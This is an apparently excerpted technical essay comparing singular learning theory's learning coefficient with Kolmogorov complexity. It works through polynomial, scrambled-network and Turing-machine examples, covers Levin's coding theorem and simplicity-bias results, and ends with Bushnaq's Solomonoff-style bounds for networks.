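However, every solution has the same learning coefficient λ. If the loss covers only the training point, it depends only on f(1), the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁₅ always changes that sum at the same rate, so λ is 1/2 at every solution.

Suppose instead that the inputs are spread over an interval and the true function is either 1 or x⁴. The excess loss then lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a parameter, so V(ε) behaves like a product of five volumes, one for each coefficient.

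- If a coefficient's true value is not zero, its volume is proportional to √ε, however many parameters it multiplies together.
- If the true value is zero and the coefficient is a product of k parameters, its volume is proportional to √ε (log 1/ε)^(k−1). The a²b² example was the case k = 2.

Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whatever its value, so λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the class, including 1 and x⁴.

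The functions differ in their multiplicity m. For the function 1, the coefficients that must vanish are products of four, three, two and one parameters. These products contribute 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 powers of the logarithm, so m = 7. For x⁴, the coefficients are products of five, four, three and two parameters, which contribute 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 powers, so m = 11. The model favours x⁴, but only through the log log n term of the free energy.

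Suppose each parameter is uniform between −2 and 2, and the learner has seen only the point (1, 1), so the coefficients must add up to 1. A polynomial is "close" to a target if its first four coefficients (all but that of x⁴) are within δ of the target's. The odds then depend only on the constant term, because a product of five such numbers is near 0 much more often than near 1.

| δ | Probability of being close to x⁴, divided by probability of being close to 1 |
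|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 120 |
| 0.000001 | 790 |

So Skalse is wrong about λ in this model but right that the learner prefers x⁴. The preference grows slowly, as the fourth power of a logarithm. At a million examples, which corresponds roughly to δ = 0.001, the factor (log n)⁴ from the free-energy formula is about 36,000, so the constants reduce the advantage about 300-fold. Filan suggested to Murfet in an interview that constant terms could easily outweigh the log log n term because it grows so slowly. Murfet agreed that this may happen at a fixed depth, but called the term "very tricky". As Murfet recalled Aoyagi's result, the multiplicity in deep linear networks rises and falls as layers are added, with larger and larger swings.

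### Cubing one parameter

A model with only two parameters makes λ itself differ. Let

f(x) = u³ + v x⁴.

The learner computes the constant function 1 only when u = 1 and v = 0. Near that setting, the errors in both coefficients change in proportion to the parameters, so each contributes 1/2 and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. It computes x⁴ only when u = 0 and v = 1. The constant term's squared error is then u⁶, which contributes 1/6, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3.

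To compare the volumes, we treat the loss as the sum of the two squared coefficient errors, ignoring cross terms. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the settings that give functions close to 1 fill an ellipse of area 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. The settings that give functions close to x⁴ fill a region of area 3.64 × 10⁻⁴, about 350 times as large. A standard Gaussian prior hardly changes this ratio, because it has the same density at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

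If the learner sees examples at several different inputs, they distinguish the two functions and the prior soon stops mattering. But if it has seen only (1, 1), then v must equal 1 − u³, and many polynomials remain possible. The constant term is within 0.001 of 0 when u lies between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of length 0.2. It is within 0.001 of 1 only on an interval of length 0.00067. To this accuracy, x⁴ is therefore about 300 times as probable as 1, and further examples at x = 1 won't change that ratio.

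Cubing v instead of u gives f(x) = u + v³ x⁴. If the parameters can be any real numbers, this model expresses the same functions as before. But the constant function 1 now has λ = 2/3 and x⁴ has λ = 1, and the odds are 300 to 1 in favour of the constant.

The preference doesn't require an exact singularity either. If the constant term is u³ + u/100, its slope at u = 0 is no longer zero, so λ = 1 for both functions, but the function x⁴ is still about 200 times as probable as the function 1 at the same accuracy. A learner can thus strongly prefer one function to another with the same λ. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the related concern that the theory's predictions are exact only if the singularity is exact, and that in large networks with finite data the errors could grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

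Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes these polynomials. The programs "return 1" and "return x⁴" differ by a few characters, and a change of programming language could reverse which is shorter. When Murfet guessed that Skalse was appealing to program length, Skalse answered that his notion was "even more pre-theoretic than that" and that x² looks like a less plausible guess than 0. So none of these polynomials is complex in the sense of needing a long program.

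### A network with flipped outputs

The scrambled network, which flips an ordinary network's output wherever the table r has a 1, does provide one, because it can be as large as we like. Let there be 20 input bits, so that r has 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. Write f ⊕ r for the table that differs from f exactly where r is 1. If the original network computes f at some setting, the scrambled one computes f ⊕ r there, so its prior over functions is

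P′(f) = P(f ⊕ r).

As in the seven-bit case, r now has the share of parameter space that the zero function had, and the learning coefficients carry over. The VC dimension doesn't change either, because if a class can produce every labelling of a set of inputs, it still can after we flip the same entries in every labelling.

If r is a record of coin tosses, K(r) is about a million bits, close to the maximum for a function on 20 bits. Yet the network computes r with some of its simplest parameter settings, including those where whole layers of neurons are dead.

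The million bits are in the map. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a result that keeps track of this cost. They consider models whose predictions a computer can calculate to any accuracy, with some technical conditions, such as that no outcome has probability zero. For such a model they construct a single machine that works as follows:

1. It starts from a description of the model and uses random bits to choose a region of parameter space, with the prior's probabilities.
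2. It draws the next piece of data from the model's prediction at the centre of the current region's grid cell.
3. It divides the region further, again at random, and repeats, with the resolution growing fast enough that the rounding errors have a finite sum.

The probability that this machine prints a given dataset is within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the probability that the model itself assigns to the data. Solomonoff's distribution Q includes this machine among all the others. Hence, for independent examples and under the conditions of Watanabe's theorem,

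−log Q(data) ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

The remainder includes the length of the model's description. The other terms are the same for the original network on labels that are all 0 and the scrambled network on labels from r, but the scrambled network's description is about a million bits longer. Listing the labels for 100,000 examples takes only 100,000 bits, so at that size the bound is worse than the one we get by listing the labels. The learning coefficient λ does appear in a bound on program length, but we can infer little about program length from a low λ without also counting the length of the model's description.

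One might then try to exclude such networks by requiring a map with a short description. This excludes a random r, but it doesn't exclude a pseudorandom one. Choose a 128-bit key at random, encrypt each input x with a standard cipher, and let r(x) be the first bit of the result. The program for r consists of the cipher and the key, which might take 10,000 bits, or one per cent of the table's length. The map's description grows by about the same amount. Moreover,

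K(f ⊕ r) ≤ K(f) + K(r) + a constant,

so every function that the scrambled network favours has a program at most about 10,000 bits longer than its counterpart in the original network.

Even so, the scrambled network fails at ordinary tasks. Suppose all the true labels are 0. The layers before the flip then have to reproduce r on the training inputs. Training them is the same as training the original network to predict the cipher's output without the key. If they did clearly better than chance on new inputs, ordinary training would have found a way to attack the cipher. Cryptographers believe that no practical attack of this kind exists for a good cipher, although nobody has proved it. The same applies to any fixed rule f that the original network learns easily, because f ⊕ r looks as random as r does. (A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could in principle discover the cipher,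 if the layers are large enough to compute it, but it would need many more examples than the original network needs to learn a constant.)

| | Original network | Scrambled, random r | Scrambled, pseudorandom r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function with the zero function's old share of parameter space | Zero function | r | r |
| Kolmogorov complexity of that function | Very small | About 1,000,000 bits | Perhaps 10,000 bits |
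| Lempel-Ziv length of its table | Very small | Near the maximum | Near the maximum |
| Extra description needed for the map | None | About 1,000,000 bits | Perhaps 10,000 bits |
| Predictions on new inputs when all labels are 0 | Good | At chance | At chance |

The pseudorandom case is a stronger objection to the parameter explanation, because simple parameters do compute functions with fairly short programs, yet generalisation still fails. There can be around 2^10,000 functions with programs of up to 10,000 bits, and a great many of them remain consistent with a few thousand training examples. An additive term in program length that is negligible compared with a million-bit table is large compared with a training set. Lempel-Ziv length is a better indicator of this failure because Lempel-Ziv compression can't exploit the cipher's structure, so the length stays high.

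### Short loops and separate weights

The scrambled network is contrived, but parameter complexity can also differ from program length in ordinary architectures. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives the example of simple functions that use a for loop, which are hard to express in a feed-forward network, and calls such cases blind spots. The slow-running function g was an extreme case, but even a fast loop can be hard to express.

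Consider the task of copying a string of n bits. A one-line loop does it for every n, so K(f | n) stays below a fixed number. A fully connected network has no loop and needs separate weights for each position. In the simplest version, with a single layer, output j is 1 if

b_j + w_j1 x₁ + … + w_jn x_n > 0,

and 0 otherwise. Correct copying requires each output to depend on its own input, and nothing that the network learns about one position carries over to another.

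We can train this network by gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero, on odd numbers only, written in binary so that the last bit is always 1. The correct last output is also always 1, so every training step raises that output's bias b_n. The weight from the last input rises by the same amount because that input is always 1, and the weights from the other inputs never fall. If the trained network is then given an even number, the last input is 0, but b_n is positive and none of the other terms is negative, so the last output is still 1.

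The network has learned to copy every bit except the last and then print 1. That rule needs a slightly longer program than plain copying, but its parameters are simpler. A bias and a weight of 1/2 each, with a combined squared norm of 1/2, are enough to exceed the threshold by 1 on every odd number. Copying the last bit with the same margin in both directions requires a bias of −1 and a weight of 2, with a combined squared norm of 5.

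The difference in program length can be large. Let n = 1,000 and suppose that 100 randomly chosen positions are always 1 in the training data. If training gets the other 900 outputs right, the network learns to copy the input at those positions and print 1 at the 100 special positions. Identifying the special positions takes about 464 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 positions out of 1,000. Plain copying fits the training data equally well without those bits.

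A network that uses the same weight and bias at every position, as a convolutional network does, doesn't make this mistake. The positions where the bit varies force the shared bias to be negative, so the network also copies the special positions correctly. Since the training data are the same in both cases, the difference comes from the parameter-function map.

### Programs that tolerate errors

A link between λ and program length should be most likely in Turing machines, since their parameters are programs. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study such programs as points in a continuous parameter space.

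A Turing machine's code is a table that lists, for each combination of tape symbol and internal state, the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Murfet and Troiani replace each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. A universal machine runs the code, and each time it reads an entry it draws a new sample from that entry's distribution, so it may misread the code. With two symbols and three states, the parameter space has 30 dimensions. Ordinary programs are the points where every distribution puts all its probability on one value.

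The loss near a correct program behaves like

H(w) = the average over inputs of (the probability of a wrong answer)².

Two programs that give the same answers on all inputs have the same loss. But H can rise at different rates around them, so their learning coefficients can differ, and so can their posterior probabilities as a result.

Error correction is one source of such differences. Suppose a program reads a certain entry once, misreads it with probability ε, and gives a wrong answer whenever it does. Then H = ε², and the entry adds 1/2 to λ. A second program does the computation three times and takes a majority vote, so it fails only if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³. H is then about 9ε⁴, and the entry adds only 1/4 to λ. To keep H below 10⁻⁶, ε must be below 0.001 in the first program, but only below about 0.018 in the second.

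Voting requires extra instructions, which can also go wrong. In an idealised case, the vote protects k entries and the voting procedure uses e additional, unprotected entries. If each entry can be misread in only one way, λ falls from k/2 to at most k/4 + e/2. The program with more entries therefore has the lower learning coefficient whenever k > 2e. Murfet and Troiani prove a more general result, in which error correction removes low-order terms from the expansion of H and so lowers an upper bound on λ.

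Both programs compute the same function f, so they have the same K(f), which depends on the shortest program rather than the most robust one. λ tends to be lower for robust programs as well as short ones, so even here ranking programs by λ can differ from ranking them by length. Murfet and Troiani treat the learning coefficient as a starting point, because they expect lower-order terms of the free energy to matter for programs too. Their results concern Turing machine codes and don't establish whether trained neural networks also tend to use error correction.

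### Are the counterexamples pathological?

In the comments on Skalse's post, the commenter who offered the "wild conjecture" about learning coefficients in different model classes also gives a reason to discount the quartic example. The commenter distinguishes *generic* symmetries, which exist at every point of parameter space, from *local* ones, which exist only at some points. The quartic has generic symmetries, since one can always double θ₁₃ and halve θ₁₄. Real networks also have local symmetries, and the commenter argues that simpler functions have more of them.

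The commenter's example is a ReLU network with one input, which computes a piecewise linear function. Each kink between two pieces has a position and a change of slope. If the true function bends at the kink, the data determine both numbers, and together they add 1 to the learning coefficient λ. If the two pieces lie on one line, the change of slope is zero, the position can vary freely until it reaches the next kink, and the pair adds only 1/2. Functions with fewer pieces therefore have lower learning coefficients.

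This is a good account of how λ and simplicity come to agree in that network. The commenter also suggests using the relative learning coefficient, which is λ minus the largest λ in the model class, so that generic symmetries cancel out. The quartic model partly supports this suggestion. Every polynomial in it has λ = 5/2, so the relative coefficient is always zero and does not favor x⁴. But the model is still biased, because extra local degeneracy appears where several factors of one product are zero.

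The cubed-parameter model is a clearer problem for the reply, because it has no symmetries and each function corresponds to exactly one pair (u, v). The loss is unusually flat only where u = 0, so the degeneracy is entirely local. Subtracting the largest λ in the class leaves x⁴ with a relative coefficient of −1/3 and the function 1 with zero. Counting a missing constant term as a kind of simplicity does not solve this problem, because replacing u³ by 0.7318 + u³ moves the flat place to polynomials whose constant term is 0.7318, which is not a simple number.

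The scrambled network has every local symmetry of the original, including dead neurons and vanished kinks. If simple functions have more of these symmetries in the original network, then functions that differ from simple ones by r have more of them in the scrambled network. The relative learning coefficients don't change either. We therefore can't infer from local symmetries that a function is simple unless we already know which functions have them.

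Skalse accepted that simpler functions probably have more local symmetries in neural networks, and called his own example "artificial and cherry-picked". But he denied that the connection holds for every way of assigning functions to parameters. The examples support him. Calling them pathological doesn't defend the general claim, because a low λ alone isn't enough reason to call a map pathological.

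More broadly, the commenter hopes that most details of an architecture won't matter. In physics, very different materials behave alike near a phase transition if they have the same symmetries, and perhaps neural networks fall into a few such classes. The commenter also expects conditional statements, for loops and composition to leave recognisable traces in the geometry of the loss. Skalse objected that fully connected and convolutional networks generalise in noticeably different ways. In the copying task, for example, sharing weights across positions changes which function the network learns from the same data. A loop may well leave a trace in both networks, but in the fully connected one the trace consists of n separate sets of weights, so the number of weights to set grows with n while the program stays the same length.

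## The coding-theorem argument and why it bounds only one side

The main attempt to supply the missing premise comes from algorithmic information theory. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse offers it as his own explanation of why networks generalise. He holds that the parameter-function map is exponentially biased toward simple functions, so random parameters compute f with probability on the order of 2^−K(f). This claim is not a tautology, because K(f) doesn't depend on the network. If the map has a short description, a theorem implies that complex functions must have small shares of parameter space. It does not imply the other half of the claim, that simple functions have large shares.

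### Levin's coding theorem

Feed a universal machine a stream of fair coin tosses as its program, and let P_U(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops. Let K be the variant of Kolmogorov complexity in which no program is the beginning of another. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that

2^−K(x) ≤ P_U(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where the constant c does not depend on x. If the shortest program for x has 20 bits and the shortest for y has 120, then x is about 2^100 times as probable as y, up to a constant factor.

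The left-hand inequality is easy to prove. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, and the probability that the coin tosses begin with those bits is 2^−K(x). Any other program that prints x only adds to the total probability of x.

The right-hand inequality is harder to prove because x might have many long programs whose combined probability is large. The proof constructs one short program to replace them. A fixed procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total, for each output, of the probability of the programs that have printed it so far. For each whole number k, when the total for x first exceeds 2^−k, the procedure reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The codewords for x contribute at most P_U(x) to the Kraft sum, and these probabilities sum to at most 1 over all outputs, so there are enough codewords for every output. The shortest codeword for x is at most two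 bits longer than log₂ 1/P_U(x). A fixed program that carries out this procedure, followed by that codeword, prints x.

A neural network is not a universal machine. Its "program" is a setting of the weights, it always halts, and there are many computations it cannot perform. For maps of this kind, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker theorem that keeps only the right-hand inequality.

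### From a share of parameter space to a program

Suppose that each weight has finite precision, so that the number of parameter settings is finite. The following program prints the table of a function f:

1. It starts with a description of the parameter-function map M, including the distribution of the parameters. This takes K(M) bits.
2. It goes through every parameter setting, works out the table that the network computes there, and adds up the share P(g) of every table g. This would take an absurdly long time, but the code for it is short.
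3. It lays these shares end to end, in a fixed order, on a line from 0 to 1. The function f occupies a stretch of length P(f).
4. It reads the first few digits of a binary fraction that lies in that stretch, and prints the table it finds there.

The digits in the last step number at most log₂ 1/P(f) + 2. Therefore

K(f) ≤ K(M) + log₂ 1/P(f) + c,

or, solving for the probability,

P(f) ≤ 2^(K(M) + c) × 2^−K(f).

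For example, suppose 1 per cent of parameter settings compute a function f. Since log₂ 100 is about 6.6, describing f takes about 6.6 bits beyond the map, plus rounding. If f's stretch runs from 0.37 to 0.38, the eight digits 01011111 identify it, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 95/256 and 96/256, or about 0.371 and 0.375. Describing a function that a millionth of parameter settings compute takes about 20 bits.

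A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives a similar derivation, in which each bit halves the parameter space until only the region that computes f is left. In a footnote, the commenter doubts whether this works for regions of awkward shape, such as a hundred scattered unit squares or a thin diagonal strip. The program above avoids this problem because it computes all the regions itself and uses the digits only to pick one function from the resulting list. The number of digits needed therefore depends on the total volume of the function's region, not on its shape.

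Every prior defines a code in which f has length log₂ 1/P(f). This length is the model-relative complexity that made the parameter explanation circular. Adding K(M) to it gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for f in a language chosen independently of the network. The K(M) term matters for maps like the scrambled network, which can give the random table r a large share of parameter space only because the map's description contains r, which makes K(M) large.

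For an ordinary network, the map has a short description. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that it consists of reading a list of parameters, putting them into a given architecture and evaluating the network on every input. For reasonable architectures, the information needed to describe these steps grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, while a typical table of outputs needs 2^n bits.

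If the network takes 20 input bits and K(M) + c is, say, 10,000 bits, then any function that fills at least 1 per cent of parameter space has a program of at most 10,007 bits. Almost every truth table on 20 input bits needs a program of more than a million bits. So a map with a short description cannot assign a large share of parameter space to a complex function, and to that extent the coding argument supplies the missing premise.

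### Which maps show the bias

Dingle and colleagues give five conditions under which they expect probability to fall with complexity in practice:

- *Limited complexity.* The map's description is much shorter than the description of a typical output.
- *Redundancy.* There are many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities can differ.
- *Size.* The number of outputs is large.
- *Nonlinearity.* A linear map can't favour any output.
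- *Good behaviour.* The map doesn't produce many pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but look complex to a compression method.

Under these conditions they replace the theorem by an approximate bound that one can test,

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, usually based on Lempel-Ziv length. The constant a is set so that the bound for the most complex outputs is about equal to the average probability over all outputs, and b is 0 unless data suggest another value.

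They also built a map that fails the first condition. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of randomly chosen 1s and −1s, then outputs a 0 for each negative result and a 1 for each of the others. The map is strongly biased, since more than half of the inputs produce fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs. But an output's probability does not correlate with its complexity. The matrix contains 1,024 random entries and an output only 32 bits, so the map contains more than enough information to favour any pattern.

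They then used matrices in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole matrix. Among 25,000 such matrices of size 20 × 20, a bias toward simple outputs appeared only when the first row was very simple. This is good evidence for the first condition, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same. It also shows that the condition can fail even when no one has built a particular table into the wiring.

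A map with a short description need not be biased. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, study the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by μx(1 − x). They start from a random x, apply the rule 25 times, and after each step write 1 if the result is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The rule is short, but when μ is close to 4 the strings it produces show no simplicity bias. The bound still holds, because an upper limit on the probability of complex strings is compatible with all strings being about equally probable. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the coding-theorem arguments "do not prove that maps are biased" and claim only that any bias will follow the bound.

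The pseudorandom version of the scrambled network meets the first condition but not the last, good behaviour, which Valle Pérez and colleagues call perhaps the least understood of the conditions. For real networks, they rely on the observation that no function in their samples had both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### The constant in small cases

The theorem puts almost no constraint on the seven-bit network. K(f) is never much above 128 bits, and in most programming languages it takes more than 128 bits to describe the network, including its layers, the ReLU rule, the distribution of the parameters and the order in which to evaluate the inputs. The bound would therefore hold even if every choice of parameters produced the table of coin tosses.

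If small networks favour simple tables, that is an experimental finding, not a consequence of the theorem. Dingle and colleagues admit that their bound works perhaps surprisingly well for small systems, and conjecture that results which can be proved only for very large outputs also hold approximately far outside that range. Their RNA data show a limit to this. RNA is a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit, and it folds into a structure that depends on their sequence. The bias toward simple structures is clear for chains of 55 units but much less clear for chains of about ten.

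### Simple functions with tiny shares

The lower bound in Levin's coding theorem has no counterpart for networks. On a universal machine, the shortest program for x is a possible input, so x has probability at least 2^−K(x). The inputs to a parameter-function map are weight settings, and there may be no setting that implements the shortest program.

For example, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* explains that a short program can compute whether an image has an odd number of black pixels by combining all the pixels with XOR. But a perceptron, a single neuron with a threshold, cannot compute this function for two or more pixels, so the function's share of the perceptron's parameter space is zero.

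Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple but improbable outputs in essentially every map they examined. In one example, they convert economic time series to strings by writing a 1 for each value above the series' average and a 0 for each value below it. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones is about a thousand times as probable as a string of ones with a single zero in the middle, although both have the same estimated complexity. Any steadily growing series gives the first string, while the second requires one very low value among many high ones.

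They argue that the upper bound on an output's probability is more fundamental than a lower bound would be. If a simple map often produced a complex output, it would in effect be creating information. No similar principle rules out a simple output that rarely occurs.

To measure how much this weakens predictions, they took pairs of outputs and guessed that the one with the lower estimated complexity was more probable, tossing a coin when the estimates were equal. Random guessing would be right half the time. They selected some pairs by running the map on random inputs and others by sampling uniformly from the list of observed outputs.

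| Map | Correct, outputs of random inputs | Correct, outputs chosen evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state transducer (a simple machine that rewrites strings) | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA structures | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The second column is probably too favourable for every map except the transducer, because the sampling of the other three missed many rare outputs. So complexity alone is a useful guide to which of two outputs is more probable when the outputs come from random inputs, but a much weaker one when they don't.

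The difference between the columns has an explanation, which Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) give in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. Suppose that the inputs are strings of B bits and that the probability of x is Δ bits below the ceiling, meaning that P(x) = 2^(−K(x) − Δ). Then 2^(B − K(x) − Δ) inputs produce x. We can describe any one of them by describing x and then giving the input's position in the list of those that produce x. Ignoring constants, this takes

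K(x) + (B − K(x) − Δ) = B − Δ bits.

Every input that leads to x is therefore compressible by at least Δ bits. By the usual counting argument, fewer than 2^(B − Δ + 1) inputs are that compressible, so the outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1 − Δ). For Δ = 10, this bound is about 0.2 per cent.

Random parameters therefore usually compute a function whose share is close to the upper bound, even if most functions are far below it. This result is about random draws, but the function someone wants a network to learn is not drawn at random from the network's prior.

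### Each simple function and all of them together

Dingle and colleagues note that even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, a randomly drawn function isn't necessarily likely to be simple, because there may be many more complex functions than simple ones.

Suppose the 2^128 tables on seven bits are ranked by complexity, with 2^k tables at level k for k from 0 to 127, and one table left over. Suppose also that each table at level k has a probability proportional to 2^−k, so that each extra bit of complexity halves it. The total probability of a level is then proportional to 2^k × 2^−k = 1, which is the same for every level.

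| Level k | Number of tables | Probability of each | Probability of the whole level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2^−7 | 1/128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^−17 | 1/128 |
| 100 | 2^100 | 2^−107 | 1/128 |
| 127 | 2^127 | 2^−134 | 1/128 |

A table at level 10 is 2^90 times as probable as a table at level 100, but a random draw is equally likely to come from either level. The draw is still far simpler than under a flat prior, with a 79 per cent chance of coming from level 100 or below instead of about one in 134 million.

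A small change in how fast a table's probability falls with k can reverse which level has more total probability. If the probability fell as 2^−1.1k, the lowest level would have about 6,700 times the total probability of the highest. If it fell as 2^−0.9k, the highest level would have about 6,700 times the total probability of the lowest. Both priors have an exponential bias toward simple functions, but random draws are mostly simple under the first and mostly complex under the second.

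### What learning requires

Even a prior that spreads its weight evenly over the levels can be good for learning if the target has its full share. Suppose the target is a table at level 20, with probability 2^−27, and the training data fix 64 of the 128 rows. A table unrelated to the target agrees with it on all 64 rows with probability 2^−64. The unrelated tables that fit the data therefore have a combined weight of about 2^−64, however the prior distributes weight among them. The target outweighs them by a factor of 2^37, or about 140 billion. The only other tables with significant weight are near-copies of the target, each of which needs extra bits to specify where it differs.

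Now suppose the target is one of the simple functions that the map rarely produces, with probability 2^−100 instead. It is still at level 20, and its probability is still below the upper bound. But the combined probability of the unrelated tables is now 2^36, or about 69 billion, times that of the target. Unless some near-copies of the target have much higher probabilities, the learner will do little better than chance on the other 64 rows.

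To find the target from few examples, a learner needs a lower bound on the target's probability, but the coding argument gives only an upper bound. The Occam bound leads to the same conclusion, because its guarantee for a function h gets worse as P(h) shrinks, however short the program for h. Levin's left-hand inequality provides the lower bound for a universal machine, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one for a network. Skalse's estimate that P(f) is on the order of 2^−K(f) includes both bounds, so the lower one needs separate evidence.

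### Why networks and not polynomials

The commenter on Skalse's post who derived the bound used it to question his explanation. The bound holds for every parameter-function map with a short description, including the polynomial fits that Skalse contrasts with neural networks.

The random polynomials that Alaskandarani and Dingle studied are an example. Each has degree 14 and random coefficients, and its output string records whether the curve is rising or falling at a series of points between 0 and 1. The strings show a clear simplicity bias. For outputs of random inputs, the guesses based on complexity were right 82 per cent of the time, slightly more often than for the other three maps. But the slope is a polynomial of degree 13, so it can change sign at most 13 times. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 with more than 13 switches therefore has probability zero, even though a one-line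 program can print it.

Such strings are blind spots for the polynomials, just as functions that rely on a loop are for feed-forward networks. The commenter thinks we need to explain why networks have fewer blind spots than other models, or why the functions they miss are less useful. Skalse's argument doesn't explain this, because it applies equally to both kinds of model. According to the commenter, singular learning theory doesn't explain it either, although it offers a way to estimate how much of parameter space a function occupies.

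Critics raised a related objection in 2020, when Skalse presented the argument in an earlier post. One critic restated the argument roughly as follows: probable functions have short codewords, short codewords correspond to short programs, and short programs tend to generalise. The critic found this uncompelling and said it could apply to any machine learning algorithm.

Skalse replied that the argument is general but not vacuous. The argument requires a model with more parameters than it needs, a map that is simple compared with the functions it produces, and some bias in the map to begin with, and not every algorithm meets these requirements. He also thought that some generality was desirable. Double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as models grow, occurs in random forests (large collections of decision trees) as well as in neural networks, so one should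 expect the two to share some mechanism. But he conceded that the argument doesn't capture how the bias arises, since it applies in exactly the same way to all network architectures, yet convolutional and recurrent networks clearly have different inductive biases.

Skalse is right that the argument has content, since the random matrix shows what can happen when the map is not simple. But the argument can't single out neural networks, as its critics say. By 2025, researchers had reported simplicity bias in protein structures, models of financial markets, systems of differential equations and deep networks, according to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*. Nobody would expect most of these systems to classify images well if used as learners.

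A good learner must then differ from a bad one in which simple functions have large shares, and this depends on details of the map that the bound leaves out. For instance, in three of the four maps that Alaskandarani and Dingle tested, strings of equal complexity became roughly exponentially less probable the more often they switched between 0 and 1. This bias helps if the targets rarely switch and hurts if they alternate. Finding the corresponding biases of a neural network requires either proving a lower bound for its particular map, as is possible for some specially built machines, or sampling random networks and looking at the functions they compute.

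## When a model's own complexity agrees with Kolmogorov complexity

Model-relative complexity and Kolmogorov complexity agree most closely when the model is itself a universal machine. Suppose we feed such a machine random programs of exactly 1,000 bits. If a function has a 20-bit program and the machine never reads past those 20 bits, the other 980 can take any values. At least 2^980 of the 2^1,000 programs then compute the function, a share of at least 2^−20. A function that needs 120 bits gets a share of about 2^−120. Although the prior over programs is uniform, functions with shorter programs get larger shares because those programs leave more bits unused.

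In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a dialogue with Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, Lucius Bushnaq suggests that neural networks learn in a way similar to Solomonoff induction. In his analogy, parameter settings correspond to programs, and weights that don't affect the output correspond to unread bits. He calls the version in his slides oversimplified. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves part of the argument and states the rest as conjectures.

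### A bound for programs with limited time and memory

Bushnaq's learner receives an input, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, sees the correct label and moves on to the next input. It predicts by Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior over all programs of a fixed length. Suppose that a probabilistic program μ generates the labels, and write C(μ) for the length of the shortest program for μ on the learner's machine. The learner's expected total loss over N examples, in bits, is then at most

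C(μ) + the expected loss of a predictor that knows μ.

This is the same guarantee as for Bayesian mixtures, where the mixture needs at most log₂ 1/w more bits than a predictor with weight w. Here the machine determines the weight of μ, rather than a person choosing it, because the weight is the fraction of all programs that implement μ. That fraction is at least 2^−C(μ).

Unlike the theorems of singular learning theory, the proof doesn't require the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution. The bound still holds if a classifier of animal pictures is given only outdoor scenes at first and indoor scenes later. But it limits only the total extra loss, all of which could come from the indoor pictures.

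To make the learner computable, Bushnaq stops every program after t steps and gives it only s cells of memory. The true process μ may need more than that. The bound then refers to any program μ* that runs within the limits:

total loss ≤ C(μ*) + the total loss of μ*.

This is useful only if some fairly short and fast program predicts the data well. Bushnaq says this often seems true in practice, but that he doesn't know why. Switching to another machine adds the length of an interpreter to the bound, as in the invariance theorem. The new machine also needs a constant multiple of the memory, and time that grows as t log t.

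### The corresponding bound for networks

For a network with D weights, Bushnaq replaces the programs by parameter settings w, with a uniform prior over a D-dimensional cube. Choose a reference setting w* and a tolerance ε. Consider all the settings for which the base-2 logarithm of the predicted probability differs from that of w* by at most ε, for both labels and on every possible input. If these settings fill a share S of the cube, define

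C(w*, ε, f) = −log₂ S,

where f stands for the architecture. The expected total loss of the Bayesian learner is then at most

C(w*, ε, f) + Nε + the total loss of w*.

The proof uses only the settings in this region. Their combined prior probability is S, which adds C bits to the bound, and each setting's loss on each example is at most ε bits higher than that of w*.

For example, suppose C is 500 bits at ε = 0.001. Over 10,000 examples, the learner's total loss is at most 510 bits more than that of w*, or about 0.05 bits more per label. Guessing would lose one bit per label. The bound holds for every w* and every ε, so we can choose the pair that makes it smallest. With more data, a smaller ε usually gives a better bound, because Nε grows with N and C does not.

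C is a better counterpart to Kolmogorov complexity than the learning coefficient λ because C is a total number of bits, while λ measures how fast such a total rises as the tolerance shrinks. But C still depends on the model. Bushnaq's definition of a network covers any family of functions with real parameters, including polynomials. The bound also holds for the scrambled network, where the random table r has a small C because the wiring contains r.

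### How C differs from the volume V(ε)

Singular learning theory uses the volume V(ε) of parameter settings whose average excess loss is at most ε. Both quantities measure a region of nearly equivalent settings, but their definitions of "nearly equivalent" differ.

| | C(w*, ε, f) | −log₂ V(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that count | Every input the network might receive | The training distribution |
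| Standard of comparison | The outputs of w* | The true label probabilities |
| Permitted error | At most ε on every input | At most ε on average |
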